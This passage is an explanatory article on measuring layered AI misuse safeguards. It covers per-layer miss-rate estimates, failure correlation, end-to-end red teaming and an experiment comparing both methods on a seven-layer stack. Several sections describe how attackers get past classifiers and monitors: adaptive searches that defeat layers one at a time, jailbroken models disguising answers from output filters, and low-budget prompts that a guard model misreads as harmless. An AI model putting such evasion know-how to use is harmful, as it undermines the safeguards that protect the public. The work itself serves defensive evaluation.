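# Measuring layered AI misuse safeguards: layer-by-layer estimates and tests of the whole system

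## How layered safeguards work and the two ways of measuring them

Misuse safeguards are the technical measures that AI developers use to keep people from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. This is roughly the definition in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI models. Developers have put most of their effort into safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI.

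Every known safeguard fails some of the time, so developers use several at once. Security engineers call this defence in depth. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, concluded that all current techniques have flaws, but that layering them can give much better protection than using any one alone.

Each safeguard in a deployed system is a layer, and the layers together are the stack. Anyone deciding whether to release a model wants to know the stack's residual rate, the share of harmful requests that get through every layer. To make a per-layer estimate, testers measure each layer separately and use the results to calculate a figure for the whole stack. In an end-to-end test, they attack the assembled system, and a single attack must get past every layer to succeed. The two methods can give very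 different results for the same system.

### From the request to the ban

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. In a typical stack of safeguards, the message goes first to an input classifier, often a smaller language model trained to tell harmful messages from harmless ones. The classifier scores the message and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, such as chemistry students' questions. A harmless request that the system blocks or declines is called a false refusal. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set every classifier under test to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat messages, so that all of them had the same false-alarm rate.

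If the message passes, the main model reads it. Developers use feedback from human or AI raters to train the model to refuse harmful requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) call this training the first line of defence against misuse, but say it is not yet robust enough to prevent all of it. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

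An output classifier checks the model's reply and can act while the model is still writing. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that operate while a model is running, describes how classifiers on the servers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can stop a reply partway through. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) call such filters system-level defences, because they sit outside the model, and call refusal training a model-level defence. They wanted both, because a jailbroken model can help its user disguise the answer from an output filter.

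Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes several classifiers that run alongside a conversation, each detecting one type of harm. When a classifier detects harm, the system may add instructions that steer Claude's reply instead of stopping it. Running a second model over every message takes time and computing power, so Kramár and colleagues worked on probes, small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity and need less computation.

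All of this happens within seconds, but account monitoring, which includes reviewing flagged conversations and banning accounts, takes hours or days. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* covers the safeguards it adopted for models that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it separates real-time classifiers from offline classification, which checks conversations afterwards. Anthropic's longer report on the same safeguards also covers access controls, intelligence about attackers, and a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for weaknesses they report. A ban cannot take back an answer the user already has, but it limits how many more attempts that user gets.

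### Estimating protection layer by layer

In the per-layer method, testers run a fixed set of harmful requests through one layer at a time and record each layer's miss rate, the share of requests it lets through. A miss is a request that a classifier fails to flag or that the model answers.

HarmBench, one of the public test sets for this work, covers 510 harmful behaviours, from cybercrime to harassment. Mazeika and colleagues built it because earlier studies had used at least nine different set-ups. They found that one neglected setting, the maximum length of the model's reply, could change the measured result by up to 30%. Miss rates from two laboratories are comparable only if somebody has checked that details like this match.

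The next step is to combine the layers' miss rates. If one layer misses a share p₁ of harmful requests and another misses p₂, the share that both miss is p₁ × p₂, assuming that a failure by one doesn't change the chance of a failure by the other. Under this independence assumption, the estimated miss rate falls quickly as layers are added. Two layers that each miss 10% would together miss 1%, and a third such layer would reduce that to 0.1%.

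Usually nobody has checked the assumption. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, observe that practical guidance recommends stacking on the ground that different defences probably make unrelated mistakes, and that the literature argues this from how different the defences look. For two layers that see the same input, the exact formula is

residual rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

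Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two layers' failures. It is 0 when the failures are unrelated and 1 when both layers miss exactly the same requests. The formula follows from the definition of correlation if, for each layer, a request scores 1 when the layer misses it and 0 otherwise. The chance that both layers miss a request is then the product of their average scores plus the covariance. The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, each of which is √(p(1 − p)). When ρ = 0, only the product remains.

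For two layers that each miss 10%, each standard deviation is 0.3, so the residual rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Residual rate | Share of the first layer's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 73% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At ρ = 0.4 the residual rate is more than four times the product, but the second layer is still worth having because it stops 54% of what the first one let through. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the general point that correlation shrinks the gain from an extra layer but doesn't eliminate it, as long as that layer blocks anything the others admit.

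Testers who know each layer's miss rate but not how the misses overlap can still bound the residual rate. The two layers cannot both fail more often than the better one fails, so the residual rate is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂. It is at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that sum is negative. For the two 10% layers, the range is 0 to 10%, so the measurements are consistent both with a stack in which each layer catches everything the other misses and with one whose second layer adds nothing. With more layers, the upper bound is still the smallest single miss rate, however the layers' misses depend on one another.

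When two layers have different miss rates, the correlation ρ between their misses cannot reach 1. If one layer misses 10% and the other 30%, ρ is at most about 0.51, and at that value the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses. A ρ of 0.5 would then mean almost complete overlap, although it sounds moderate.

Karne's experiment shows how large the overlap can be even without an attacker. The main model was Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and the test set held 647 harmful requests from three public collections. In a version that stated each request plainly, the model answered 71 of them, or 11%. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, flagged 77% of the 647 and missed 23%. If the two layers failed independently, about 2.5% of the requests would get past both. But the classifier flagged only 35% of the 71 requests the model answered, so about 46 requests, 7% of the set,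 got past both. Those counts imply a ρ of about 0.35. Karne attributes the overlap to the model and the classifiers both treating openly stated harm as the sign of harm, so they tend to overlook the same requests.

Monitors (Karne's term for the classifiers and probes) overlapped less with each other. Karne combined seven of them in all 21 possible pairs and tried each pair on 344 requests that the model refused in one wording and answered in another. In fifteen pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than they would if their misses were independent, mostly by a small margin. The best pair let through 163 requests, compared with a predicted 149. These tests don't measure the monitors' overlap with the model's own refusals, because the model had answered all 344 requests in some wording.

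Testers who keep the result for every request don't need ρ. They can count the harmful requests on which every layer failed when tested alone, which gives an intersection estimate. This estimate doesn't assume that the layers fail independently, but it does assume that they work in parallel on identical text. Deployed layers usually work in sequence, and a layer that alters the prompt changes what the next layer receives. The count also isn't meaningful if testers prepared a separate attack for each layer, because the text that got past the classifier and the text that got past the model may share only an aim. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that intersecting such results can mislead in either direction.

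### A published calculation

Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, proposes a seven-layer design for government chatbots and calculates its strength by multiplying the layers' miss rates. The calculation covers an attack that unfolds over many messages and meets four of the layers. The miss rates are 30% for a filter that judges the meaning of messages, 15% for a layer that tracks the state of the conversation, 20% for an anomaly detector and 5% for human reviewers. Patil estimated all four from the literature rather than measuring them. Multiplied together, they imply that 0.045% of such attacks, or about one in 2,200, would get past all four layers.

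Patil does not rest on that figure, because three of the layers depend on understanding the same language and may fail together. The correction is

corrected rate = (product of miss rates)^(1 − ρ) × (highest single miss rate)^ρ

When ρ is 0, this formula gives the product, and when ρ is 1, it gives the weakest layer's miss rate, 30%. Patil's table lists 0.8% for ρ = 0.3, 3.5% for ρ = 0.5 and 8.2% for ρ = 0.7, but the printed formula and inputs give about 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.3%. With either set of numbers, a mild correlation raises the estimate at least sevenfold.

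The correction is a heuristic, as Patil says, and its ρ is not the correlation in the exact formula. The correction can also give results outside the limits set out above. If human reviewers miss only 5% of attacks, as the design assumes, the four layers together cannot miss more than 5%, but the table gives 8.2%.

The 5% miss rate for reviewers itself looks doubtful. Patil bases it on reviewers catching most of the flagged cases they receive, but in this design the automated layers mostly determine which cases reach reviewers. Reviewers therefore see little of an attack that gets past those layers. Without the 5% factor, the product is 0.9%, twenty times the headline figure.

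Patil also ran 716 adversarial scenarios against a simulation of four automated layers, the three above and a simpler input filter. The simulation missed 27.1% of them. This does not directly test the 0.045% estimate, because the simulation left out the reviewers and 516 of the scenarios were single requests from public test sets. The simulation caught all 40 conversations that escalated step by step, the kind of attack in the calculation. But Patil wrote those conversations, and catching all 40 is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 9%. Patil acknowledges that the estimates need empirical validation.

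False refusals also add up across layers. If each layer can block on its own, the share of harmless requests that the stack blocks is one minus the product of the shares that each layer lets pass. Patil estimates false refusal rates between zero and 3.5% for each of seven layers and 7.8% for the whole stack, which Patil considers unacceptable for a public service. The estimate falls to 2.6% if some layers raise a flag instead of blocking. Karne measured a similar increase: two monitors that each flagged 1% of harmless messages flagged 1.5% to 1.9% as a pair. When Karne held the pairs to 1% in total, no pair that blocked on either monitor's flag did better than the best single monitor. A fair comparison between a stack and a single layer therefore has to hold the false refusal rate equal.

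### Attacking the assembled system

In an end-to-end test, testers try to get harmful content out of the complete system. The test may be red teaming (authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses) by the developer's staff or hired specialists, pre-deployment testing by a government institute, or a bug bounty open to outsiders. Testers report results in several units.

The most common measure is the attack success rate, which Mazeika and colleagues define as the percentage of test cases that get the model to produce the harmful behaviour. For a whole stack of safeguards, it is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful content or action, and it depends heavily on who is making the attempts.

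Another unit is effort, meaning the hours or money an attacker needs for a first success. Timm and colleagues estimated that finding one broadly effective jailbreak with their toolkit cost an average of $58 for one commercial model and $278 for another. Where they found none, they gave a statistical lower bound on the cost. For example, if 1,000 candidate attacks all fail, the true success rate is at most about 0.3% at 95% confidence, so finding a working attack, if one exists, should take more than 300 tries on average. The bound covers only attacks like those in the sample. Like a bounty that ends without a winner, it can't show whether a system is impossible to break or only expensive to break.

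Testers also report whether they found a universal jailbreak, one that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. This matters because someone planning a weapon needs answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that gets only one answered is of limited use. Anthropic made universal jailbreaks the focus of its measures for models that might help with such weapons. Testers use different thresholds for what counts as universal. Timm and colleagues require a jailbreak to succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one domain, and some of the jailbreaks they count as universal would not qualify under a stricter threshold.

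Attacks in any of these tests may be fixed or adaptive. Testers prepare a fixed attack in advance and send it unchanged to every system, while an adaptive attacker changes approach in response to the defence. Timm and colleagues count an attack as adaptive only if its method searches against the live target, so a prompt that an AI wrote without seeing the target's replies is fixed (they call it "static"). The first version of their standard leaves out adaptive methods, so a model that passes has met only a minimum standard.

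Fixed attacks make comparison easy, but they become outdated because developers patch the prompts that circulate widely. An old set therefore makes a new system look safer than it is. Patil cites a study in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks beat them more than 90% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed required adaptive attacks in their experiment, so every attacker knows which defence it faces, except for one defence where their budget did not allow this.

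Multiplying miss rates is also unreliable when the attacker adapts. The product assumes that the attacker sends requests blindly and must get past every layer by chance in a single try. An attacker who can tell which layer stopped a request, and who can keep progress against one layer while working on the next, can defeat the layers one at a time. If two layers each stop nine tries in ten, this attacker needs about 20 tries, 10 for each layer, while the blind attacker needs about 100. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, McKenzie and colleagues defeated a safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages in sequence.

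### Attempts and attackers

A residual rate applies to each attempt, and attackers can try again, so a 1% rate doesn't mean that the system stops 99 attackers out of 100. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at 1%, an attacker has a 50% chance after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after 300. Even at CivicShield's 0.045%, an attacker has about a 13% chance over 300 attempts.

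The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so it can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. A 1% residual rate might mean that every harmful request has a 1% chance of getting through on each try, so repeated tries make success more likely. It might also mean that 1% of requests always get through and the rest never do, in which case repeating a blocked request achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts.

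Published rates often mix two units, the attempt and the attacker. Karne drew eight replies to each request and counted the request as answered if any of them complied, so its measure falls between a rate per attempt and a rate per attacker. A request that the model answers 2% of the time would count as answered in about 15% of such trials.

Account monitoring can reduce the number of attempts an attacker makes, but it hardly changes the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so it does not belong in a product of miss rates. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the developer bans an account after 20 attempts, the attacker has an 18% chance of at least one success with each account and needs 15 accounts to make 300 attempts. How much bans help depends on how hard it is to open a new account. Neither a test of the classifiers alone nor an end-to-end test in which the developer exempts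 the testers from bans can measure this effect.

### Why testers use both

A developer can rerun layer tests on the same requests whenever a classifier changes, without hiring anyone, and see within the day whether the change helped. The tests also show which layer failed. In Patil's simulation, 43.6% of the adversarial scenarios were caught only by the filter that judged meaning, while no other layer was alone in catching more than 1.1%. A single figure for the whole stack would not have shown how much it depended on that filter. Layer tests can also help compare two versions of a system when every attack on both fails, because the miss rates of their layers may still differ a good deal.

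Part of the weakness in layer tests is easy to fix. Karne proposes reporting a monitor's catch rate on the requests that the main model would answer, since catching a request that the model would refuse anyway adds nothing. This takes a few thousand sampled replies and a judge to label them. It directly measures the overlap between the monitor's catches and the model's refusals, but only for the requests in the test set.

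End-to-end tests measure the system an attacker would face, including the order of the layers, the thresholds in force and any configuration mistakes. They require no assumption about correlation, because the result already includes any overlap between the layers' failures. But they are slow and expensive, and their results depend on the testers' skill, time and access. When successes are rare, the estimated success rate is imprecise. To show with 95% confidence that a residual rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 independent attempts with no successes, and that result holds only for the kinds of attempts they made. When an attack succeeds, testers may not be able to tell which layer should have caught the request. After the developer changes a layer, the old results no longer describe the system.

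Estimating a stack's residual rate from its individual layers is appealing largely because it takes fewer resources than testing the whole stack. The estimate is reliable only if the dependence between layers is known or small. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried both methods on only one stack, and the per-layer estimate was lower than the measured residual rate in every comparison precise enough to distinguish the two.

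## A seven-layer stack measured both ways

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards one at a time, used the results to calculate how well all seven should work together, and then attacked the assembled stack.

The experiments used Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, two open-weight models that anyone can download. Both date from 2023 and are very small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Most of the results come from Vicuna, which is easy to jailbreak. Without safeguards, Vicuna gave harmful answers to 7% of plainly worded harmful requests, and to 74% when an automated attacker worked on them. Llama-2 refuses much more readily, and the same attacker succeeded against it only 15% of the time.

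### The layers and the attackers

The table lists the layers in the order the stack applies them. Each attack success rate is for Vicuna with only that layer in place. The false refusal rates come from 100 harmless prompts, which are harder to tell from harmful requests than ordinary messages are because the benchmark pairs them with its harmful prompts.

| Layer | What it does | Attack success rate with this layer alone | False refusals |
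|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts containing very improbable text | 72% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks prompts with unusual patterns of tokens (word fragments) | 74% | 8% |
| Middle probe | Reads the model's activity midway through the network | 73% | 26% |
| Early probe | Reads the model's activity near the start of the network | 75% | 15% |
| Guard model | A separate AI classifier that checks prompts and replies | 3% | 26% |
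| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds text to the model's instructions that encourages refusal | 75% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Alters copies of the prompt and returns a reply from the majority | 65% | 20% |
| No safeguard | | 74% | 8% |

Only the guard model made a large difference. The perturbation aggregator helped a little, and the other five layers left the attack success rate within the margin of error of the undefended model's.

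The results come from two automated attackers. The main one, the high-budget attacker, was told which layer it faced and whether the layer had blocked each try, and it made a median of 720 tries for each harmful behaviour. The low-budget attacker used a different method and made 24. In each test, the high-budget attacker targeted the same 100 harmful behaviours three times, with fresh random choices each time, for 300 attempts in total. A separate AI model graded the replies.

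Each attack on a defended model started from the prompts that the attack on the undefended model had found, so it had more search in total. This is why two layers in the table have slightly higher rates than no safeguard. The higher rates don't mean that these layers help the attacker.

As a control, the researchers ran the attack repeatedly against the undefended model and checked whether it succeeded on the same behaviours each time. Safeguards can't explain any agreement between those runs, because the model had none.

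### Three ways of measuring joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that earlier work had treated three different quantities as one.

The most accessible measure is behaviour-level overlap. Testers attack the model behind one layer, then separately behind another, and check whether both attacks succeeded on the same harmful behaviours. Because each attack has its own prompts, the result shows only whether each layer can be bypassed for the same harmful aims.

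Input-level overlap, the chance that two layers fail on the same text, is the overlap in the exact formula for the residual rate of two layers. To measure it, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all 800 final prompts from eight searches (one against each layer and one against the undefended model) through every layer.

The remaining quantity is the residual rate of the assembled stack. The attacker prepares prompts for the whole stack, and each prompt must get past every layer.

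The two kinds of overlap differed widely for the likelihood filter and the early probe, whose correlation was 0.58 at the behaviour level and 1.00 at the input level. The input-level correlation was perfect because neither layer blocked any of the 800 prompts. Both passed along the undefended model's responses, so their results matched each other and the results with no safeguard. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the two mechanisms share every weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed noticed that neither layer was blocking anything only because they had scored the undefended model on the same prompts, and they recommend that everyone do so.

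A layer can also block many prompts while adding little protection. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but the results with and without it were almost identical (a correlation of 0.965) because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

The residual rate can't be worked out from either kind of overlap. Testing the other layers on prompts written to beat one layer measures how they handle those prompts, but an attacker targeting every layer would write different ones. The overlaps can't be worked out from the residual rate either, since a stack that lets through 3% of attacks could have many layers that each block some of the other 97% or one layer that blocks all of it.

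At the behaviour level, the layers fail together, but no pair did so measurably more than two runs of the same attack with no layers present. Among the fifteen pairs of layers that exclude the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Three control runs of the attack on the undefended model correlated with each other at 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. The most correlated pair of layers, the two probes, exceeded that average by 0.026, much less than the spread among the three control values. Without the control, the correlations between layers would have looked like strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

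### Six layers without the guard model

The guard model stopped so much that any stack containing it had a residual rate close to zero. Almost any estimation method would look accurate at such a low rate, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested a stack of the other six layers.

Multiplying the six layers' attack success rates gives a residual rate of about 14%, while the intersection estimate was 47%. When the researchers attacked the assembled six-layer stack, 57% of attempts succeeded (95% interval: 51% to 62%). The best single layer, the perturbation aggregator, let through 65% of attempts by itself.

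The gap between 57% and 47% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0018), and it appeared in all three runs, at 12, 9 and 9 percentage points. A developer who trusted the intersection estimate would expect five more layers to lower the residual rate from 65% to 47%, but the measured drop was less than half that.

The product did much worse, partly because it counts the model's own resistance six times. Each rate in the table is for the model and one layer together, and Vicuna alone already resists 26% of attacks. Counting the undefended model's 74% attack success rate once, then reducing it by the proportion each layer achieved when tested alone, gives about 62%. That is closer to the measured 57% than the intersection estimate is, and it errs on the cautious side. This is only weak support for multiplication, though, because most of these layers had little effect. Readers of such calculations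 should still check whether the rates describe layers alone or layers combined with a model.

| Stack (Vicuna) | Product | Intersection estimate | Measured end to end | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, no guard model | 14% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Middle probe and early probe | 55% | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal-priming prompt | 55% | 67% | 76% | 73% |
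| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | 48% | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| All seven layers | 0.4% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

(The products are arithmetic from the rates of the single layers.)

In all four pairs, the assembled stack let through 7 to 9 points more than the intersection estimate predicted. No pair blocked more than its stronger layer did alone, so adding the weaker layer would increase computation and false refusals without improving protection.

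For the full seven-layer stack, the measured rate was 2.3%, against 1.7% for the intersection estimate and 3.0% for the guard model alone. Those are 7, 5 and 9 successes in 300 attempts, too few to tell the rates apart. Reliably distinguishing 2.3% from 1.7% would take about 7,000 attempts for each, by the standard formula for two independent samples. So the experiment can't show whether the per-layer estimate was accurate for this stack or whether the six extra layers improved on the guard model.

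Llama-2 showed the same pattern at lower rates. Its six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attempts, almost five times the intersection estimate of 1.3%. The refusal-priming prompt alone let through 5.3%, so the stack was no better than its best layer. With the guard model included, none of the 300 attempts succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed report this as finding no successful attack within their budget and don't claim that the residual rate is zero.

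### Some requests are easy against every layer

Layers fail together partly because some harmful behaviours are easier to get out of a model than others. In a statistical model fitted to the Vicuna results, the choice of behaviour accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded. Adjusting for how often each behaviour got through with no safeguard reduced the average correlation between layers from 0.59 to 0.17. Difficulty explained even more of the overlap under a second method of adjustment. On Llama-2, adjustment reduced the correlation by only about a third, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

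Engineers ran into this problem with ordinary software in the 1980s. Some critical systems ran several programs written by separate teams to the same specification, hoping they would not make the same mistakes. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that the programs' failures were not independent. A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had shown that differences in difficulty between cases are enough to make independently written programs fail together, even if the teams share nothing else. Later researchers studied whether antivirus products fail independently.

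The mathematics is short. Suppose that each request has its own probability θ of getting past a layer, and that two equally strong layers fail independently on any given request. The share of requests that gets past both is the average of θ², and

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product that the independence assumption gives. The second is an excess that appears whenever requests differ in difficulty. For example, if half of the requests get past each layer 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, each layer has a miss rate of 50%. Multiplying the miss rates gives 25% getting past both layers, but the true figure is 41%. If the layers are different, the covariance of their two probabilities replaces the variance. It is negative when the requests that are easy against one layer are hard against the other, and the pair then misses fewer requests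 than the product implies. Designers who look for diverse safeguards hope for a negative covariance, but Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair that clearly had one.

In Yang's own tests, which involved no adaptive attacker, two AI judges of agents' actions together missed 5.2% of the dangerous actions, compared with the 1.1% predicted by multiplying the two judges' individual miss rates.

This explains why the product is too low, but not why the intersection estimate is too low. An intersection counts results behaviour by behaviour, so it already includes the easy behaviours that get past every layer.

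### Luck in the search

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to how the layers interact once assembled. Their figures suggest that chance in the attacker's search also contributed to the gap and may account for most of it.

The two probes make a good test case because they had no effect here. Neither blocked any of the prompts that the high-budget attacker had prepared against it, and a probe doesn't change the model's reply because it only reads the model's activity. As expected, the pair performed like no safeguard at all, with 75% of attacks getting through, against 74% for the undefended model. Yet the intersection estimate for the pair was 67%, and interaction between the layers can't explain the gap because neither layer did anything.

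The control explains the missing points. Two runs of the same attack on the undefended model each succeed about 74% of the time, with a correlation of 0.62. The share of behaviours on which both runs succeed is therefore

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

This is the same 67%. An intersection estimate for two runs against no safeguards would be about 7 points below the true rate, because it drops every behaviour that either search missed by chance. The gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points. An estimate for six layers intersects six searches, each of which can miss behaviours by chance, so the loss should be larger, and the gap there was 10 points.

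The intersection estimate counts a failed search as a successful defence, but a search can fail for reasons that have little to do with the layer. On Llama-2, the attack on the undefended model succeeded on 15% of behaviours. When the same attacker targeted the perturbation aggregator, it found prompts that succeeded on 42% of behaviours against the undefended model, so the original search had missed many behaviours it could have elicited. One partial remedy would be to run several searches against each layer and count a behaviour as reachable if any of them succeeds. That would raise the intersection estimate but would still leave out interactions between layers.

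Chance can distort the end-to-end test in the opposite direction. An earlier version of the same paper reported an intersection estimate of 19% for six layers, but in 100 attempts on the assembled stack, the search found no prompt that every layer would accept. That version relied on a single run and set its thresholds on the same 100 harmless prompts it used to measure false refusals. Setting the thresholds on 805 unrelated instructions instead raised the share of attacks that the token-anomaly statistic alone let through from 35% to 64%. The later version has new thresholds, three runs and a reworked set of controls, and its six-layer stack let through 57% of attacks.

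The two versions differ in too many ways to attribute the reversal to any one change. But the earlier one shows that a reassuring 0% can result from an attack that was too weak.

### Layers that change what later layers receive

The clearest evidence that the layers interact comes from false refusals. Tested one at a time, the seven layers each refused between 8% and 39% of the 100 harmless prompts. Together they refused 60 different prompts, so the per-layer estimate for the stack was 60%. The assembled stack refused 83% in all three runs. It refused all 60 of those prompts and another 23 that no layer had refused alone.

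Those 23 come from the way the layers work. Nobody was attacking, so they can't come from luck in an attacker's search. A filter that either blocks a prompt or passes it on leaves the prompt unchanged for the next layer. But the refusal-priming prompt changes the model's instructions, and the perturbation aggregator replaces the user's prompt with altered copies. The model then answers altered prompts under altered instructions, a combination that no single-layer test included. The probes also read the model's activity as it processes this altered input.

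Assuming the layers were independent would have given a combined figure of 81%, close to the measured 83%, but the match is a coincidence. The layers' refusals overlapped a good deal when each was tested alone, which lowered the combined figure to 60%. Interactions between the layers then raised it by more than the overlap had lowered it.

On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, from a public test for excessive refusal, the per-layer estimate of the refusal rate was 90%, and the assembled stack refused 398 of the 400. Vicuna with no safeguards refused 16%, so most of the refusals came from the layers. These prompts resemble harmful requests, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. The researchers had set the thresholds to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but the middle probe still blocked 26% of the harmless prompts that the benchmark pairs with harmful ones.

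The guard model alone let through 3.0% of attacks and refused 26% of the harmless prompts. The whole stack let through 2.3% and refused 83%. The six additional layers more than tripled the false refusals and stopped two more attacks out of 300, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Llama-2 was not useful for comparison because it refused half of the paired harmless prompts before the researchers added any layers, and the complete stack refused every harmless prompt in both sets.

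Interactions between layers can also weaken protection. The perturbation aggregator takes a majority vote over altered copies of a prompt, on the assumption that altering an adversarial prompt breaks the attack and most copies will be refused. On a model whose refusals are fragile, the alterations could break the refusal instead, and the vote would return a harmful answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed saw signs of this on Llama-2. On the prompts prepared against the aggregator, 23 behaviours got through only with the aggregator and 12 only without it. With so few cases, the difference could be chance (p = 0.09). On Vicuna, the same layer reduced the attack success rate.

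### A layer's strength depends on the attack

Estimates from single layers also assume that each layer's miss rate stays the same when the attack changes, which can be badly wrong. The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts from a fixed attack that reused the same text for every behaviour, but none of the 100 prepared by the high-budget attacker. A test using only the fixed attack would have been accurate for that attack but made the filter look perfect.

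The guard model seemed to be the exception. It blocked 96% to 98% of prompts, whether they were plain requests, the fixed attack or written by the high-budget attacker. But 19% of the low-budget attacker's attempts got through, compared with 3% of the high-budget attacker's, even though the low-budget attacker made about one-thirtieth as many. The confidence intervals don't overlap (15% to 24%, and 2% to 6%). Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard model classified the high-budget attacker's prompts as jailbreak attempts and many of the low-budget attacker's as harmless requests.

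They add that the guard model is still useful, since 81% of the low-budget attacker's attempts failed against it. But this attacker succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguard in place, and 22% is inside the guard model's confidence interval, so the guard model made no measurable difference here.

The ranking of the layers also changed with the attacker. Against the high-budget attacker, the guard model was by far the best layer, and the refusal-priming prompt had no effect, with 75% of attacks getting through. Against the low-budget attacker, the refusal-priming prompt was the best of the seven, letting through 7%. A developer who chose layers using one attacker's results would keep the wrong one for the other. Combining the guard model's 3% with another layer's rate from a different attack would give a figure that doesn't correspond to any attacker.

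Older work on redundancy offers limited help with this. In the models that Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed in 2001, and that Littlewood and Strigini applied to security in 2004, the demands on a system come from a fixed, possibly unknown, distribution. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that an attacker on an AI system chooses the demands, and can choose them to exploit weaknesses the layers share. An overlap measured under one attacker therefore doesn't carry over to the next. They suggest treating the diversity that a weak attacker reveals as an upper limit.

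In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), conventional attacks on a multi-layered defence succeeded 0% of the time, while an attack aimed at the whole pipeline succeeded 71% of the time, according to FAR.AI's summary.

### How far the results carry

The grading is the weakest part of the experiment. In 4.7% of cases, the AI grader changed its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded when Alotaibi and Ahmed sent it the same prompt twice, so they took the majority of five verdicts for each reply. The grader also declined to judge 240 of about 8,000 replies. Most of those 240 were harmful, and a second AI grader judged them. On ordinary replies, the two graders' agreement was only fair to moderate, with Cohen's kappa between 0.33 and 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

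One of the two researchers then labelled 618 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts, concentrating on the difficult ones. On the 341 replies where the grader's five verdicts had been split, the researcher agreed with the majority 56% of the time, no better than chance. On a sample of 80 replies where the grader had been unanimous, they agreed 79% of the time. The researcher judged more replies harmful than the grader did, 494 against 402, so the published attack success rates are probably somewhat low. Substituting the researcher's labels raised the rates for individual layers by up to 6 percentage points.

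Errors of that size can't turn the guard model's 3% into 74%. They matter more for comparisons among the weak layers and for the intersection estimate. If the grader wrongly marks one reply as harmless, that behaviour drops out of the intersection, however many other layers it got past. Such errors lower the estimate, as bad luck in the search does, and some of the 10-point gap may come from them. The direction of the gap is more certain than its size, because the measured rate was higher than the estimate in all fifteen comparisons, which covered the six-layer stack and the four pairs in each run.

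The researchers tested only one order of the layers, with the text filters that need little compute first and the layers that change the model's reply last. Because some layers alter what others receive, the residual rate could be higher or lower in a different order. The tests used only single messages, so they did not cover users who build up to a request over a long conversation, or developers who ban an account after a few blocked attempts. They also did not include a model of commercial size. The results do not show whether the intersection estimate would be wrong by a similar amount, or even in the same direction, for a stack around a current model.

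The method is also hard to apply to such a stack, because the correlation between two layers is undefined if one of them never fails and very unstable if one almost never does. The guard model rarely failed on Vicuna and failed even less on Llama-2, where it let through about 1% of attacks. On Llama-2 the control was unstable as well. The three pairs of runs against the undefended model agreed at 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, because the attack succeeded on too few behaviours to give a steady figure. After two runs the Vicuna result seemed clearly confirmed, but that confirmation disappeared with the third. The method works best on weak safeguards, and Alotaibi and Ahmed regard measuring the overlap between strong ones as an open problem.

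## Anthropic's classifiers: automated scores, a private bounty and a public challenge

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack around small models from 2023. Anthropic has published tests of a stack around its commercial Claude models. The main layers of that stack are filters called Constitutional Classifiers. When Anthropic attacked them with a prepared set of prompts, 4.4% of the attacks succeeded. It also paid invited bounty hunters to break them, and none found a universal jailbreak. In a later public challenge open to anyone on the internet, four participants got past every level.

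### How the classifiers work

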